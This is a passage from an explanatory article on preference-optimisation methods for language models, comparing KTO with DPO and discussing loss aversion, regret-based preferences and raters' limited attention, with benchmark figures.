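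By default, KTO has no loss aversion, because λ_D and λ_U are both 1 and its S-shaped value curve is symmetrical. It keeps diminishing sensitivity but leaves out probability weighting. DPO's implied value curve is closer to a loss-averse one. Falling 1 unit below the reference point lowers the value 1.6 times as much as rising 1 unit above it raises it, and the ratio is 2.5 for 2 units. These ratios come from the Bradley–Terry formula, not from measurements of raters.

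Developers use the weights mainly to balance the data. If there are 10 bad answers for every good one, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a λ_D of 10 to 15 and a λ_U of 1. They also tried different weights while training one model on equal numbers of good and bad answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on tests of school mathematics (GSM8K), programming (HumanEval) and mixed reasoning (BBH).

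| Training method | GSM8K | HumanEval | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0 | 30.1 | 44.1 |
| KTO, equal weights | 53.5 | 30.9 | 52.6 |
| KTO without the reference point | 49.5 | 30.7 | 49.0 |
| KTO, bad answers count double | 47.0 | 32.2 | 30.5 |
| KTO, good answers count double | 43.0 | 32.1 | 45.3 |

Doubling the weight on bad answers, the setting closest to a lambda of 2, slightly improved the programming score and lowered the other two scores. The feedback was also synthetic, so KTO's advantage here can't come from modeling human raters better.

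KTO doesn't correct for loss aversion or framing in the labels. Suppose raters with low expectations label an answer good and raters with high expectations label it bad. If KTO weights good and bad labels equally, the values it assigns to the answer under the two labels always add up to 1, so one good label and one bad label cancel. If 80 percent of the labels come from raters with high expectations, training makes the answer less probable. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove a similar result for contradictory preferences between two answers, where KTO with equal weights favours the majority's choice.

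Raising λ_U to 2 would push the model away from any answer that fewer than two thirds of raters approve. If loss-averse raters already reject too many answers, this would make the bias worse. To correct it, a developer would have to measure how readily the raters reject answers, then give their rejections less weight. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that a value function for money gambles almost certainly differs from how people judge text.

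### How KTO has performed since

In the original experiments, KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. It did significantly better on two of the three Llama models, and the two methods did not differ significantly on the four Pythia models. Later comparisons have been mixed. In *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025), KTO ranked tenth of 11 methods on MT-Bench, a chatbot test. It averaged 8.78 across four models, compared with 9.05 for DPO. Almost all of that gap came from one Mistral model, on which KTO scored 7.9 and DPO 8.9.

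KTO did much better than DPO in experiments reported in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026). With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, KTO won 34.7 percent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 after a correction for answer length, compared with 23.9 percent for DPO. AI models judged the answers, so the result doesn't show that KTO models human raters better.

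Two of KTO's designers have since added the missing probability weighting. In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) found that KTO, DPO and a third method won 1.3 to 1.6 times as often when they trained on answers the current model had just written rather than a fixed set. Ignoring parts of each answer, chosen by a rule based on probability weighting, closed that gap when the fixed data was good enough. The researchers assumed that people distort the probabilities of text as they do those of monetary outcomes, because measuring perceptions of so many possible answers is impractical.

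Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, use KTO's S-shaped curve to train simulated agents on control tasks. They say their separate weights for safe and unsafe behaviour reflect loss aversion, but they set the weights from the number of safe and unsafe examples and a setting the designer chooses, not from raters' choices.

### Regret and limited attention

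Kim and colleagues argue that raters judge an answer by where they expect it to lead and how far it falls short of the best the model could have done, a shortfall called regret. Suppose two half-finished solutions to a maths problem have earned no points so far. One has a 90 percent chance of ending in the right answer and the other a 20 percent chance, while the best possible continuation is certain to succeed. A reward based on points earned so far scores the two equally. A rater who minimises regret prefers the first, because its regret is 0.1 and the other's is 0.8.

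Regret-based Preference Optimization (RePO) trains a language model on the assumption that human raters' preferences follow a regret formula. It beat DPO on most tests, but KTO beat the main version of RePO on all five maths tests with the larger of two Qwen models. The experiments used synthetic preferences, AI judges and maths problems with known answers, so they show that the formula can be useful for training, but not that human raters follow it.

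Loss aversion also has no obvious role in the regret model. If the benchmark is the best possible answer, no answer can count as a gain. Loss aversion would then leave the ranking unchanged, as it does for the driver who only ever faces losses.

Xing proposes that raters often miss differences between answers because checking them takes effort. In this model, the log-odds of choosing one answer over another are

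default + attention × true difference in reward

The default includes habits such as favouring the first answer, and raters' attention can vary from pair to pair. Suppose answers A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Raters prefer A to B and A to C 55 percent of the time, but they prefer B to C 73 percent of the time because that difference is easier to see. The majority choice is correct for every pair, but a Bradley–Terry learner ranks B above A because B has the higher Borda count, winning 59 percent of its comparisons on average while A wins 55 percent.

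Xing proves that choices alone can't separate reward, attention and defaults, and suggests recording how long raters take. In the experiment with tilted bars, people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Slow answers could therefore help identify real ties, although Xing didn't test this on people rating text.

The default term in Xing's formula can absorb the effect of loss aversion. In the earlier example, the log-odds of choosing answer B over answer A are −1 when A comes first and 2.5 when B comes first. The formula fits both exactly, with attention of 0.75 and a default of 1.75 in favour of whichever answer comes first. A rater with no loss aversion but a strong habit of picking the first answer would make the same choices on that pair.
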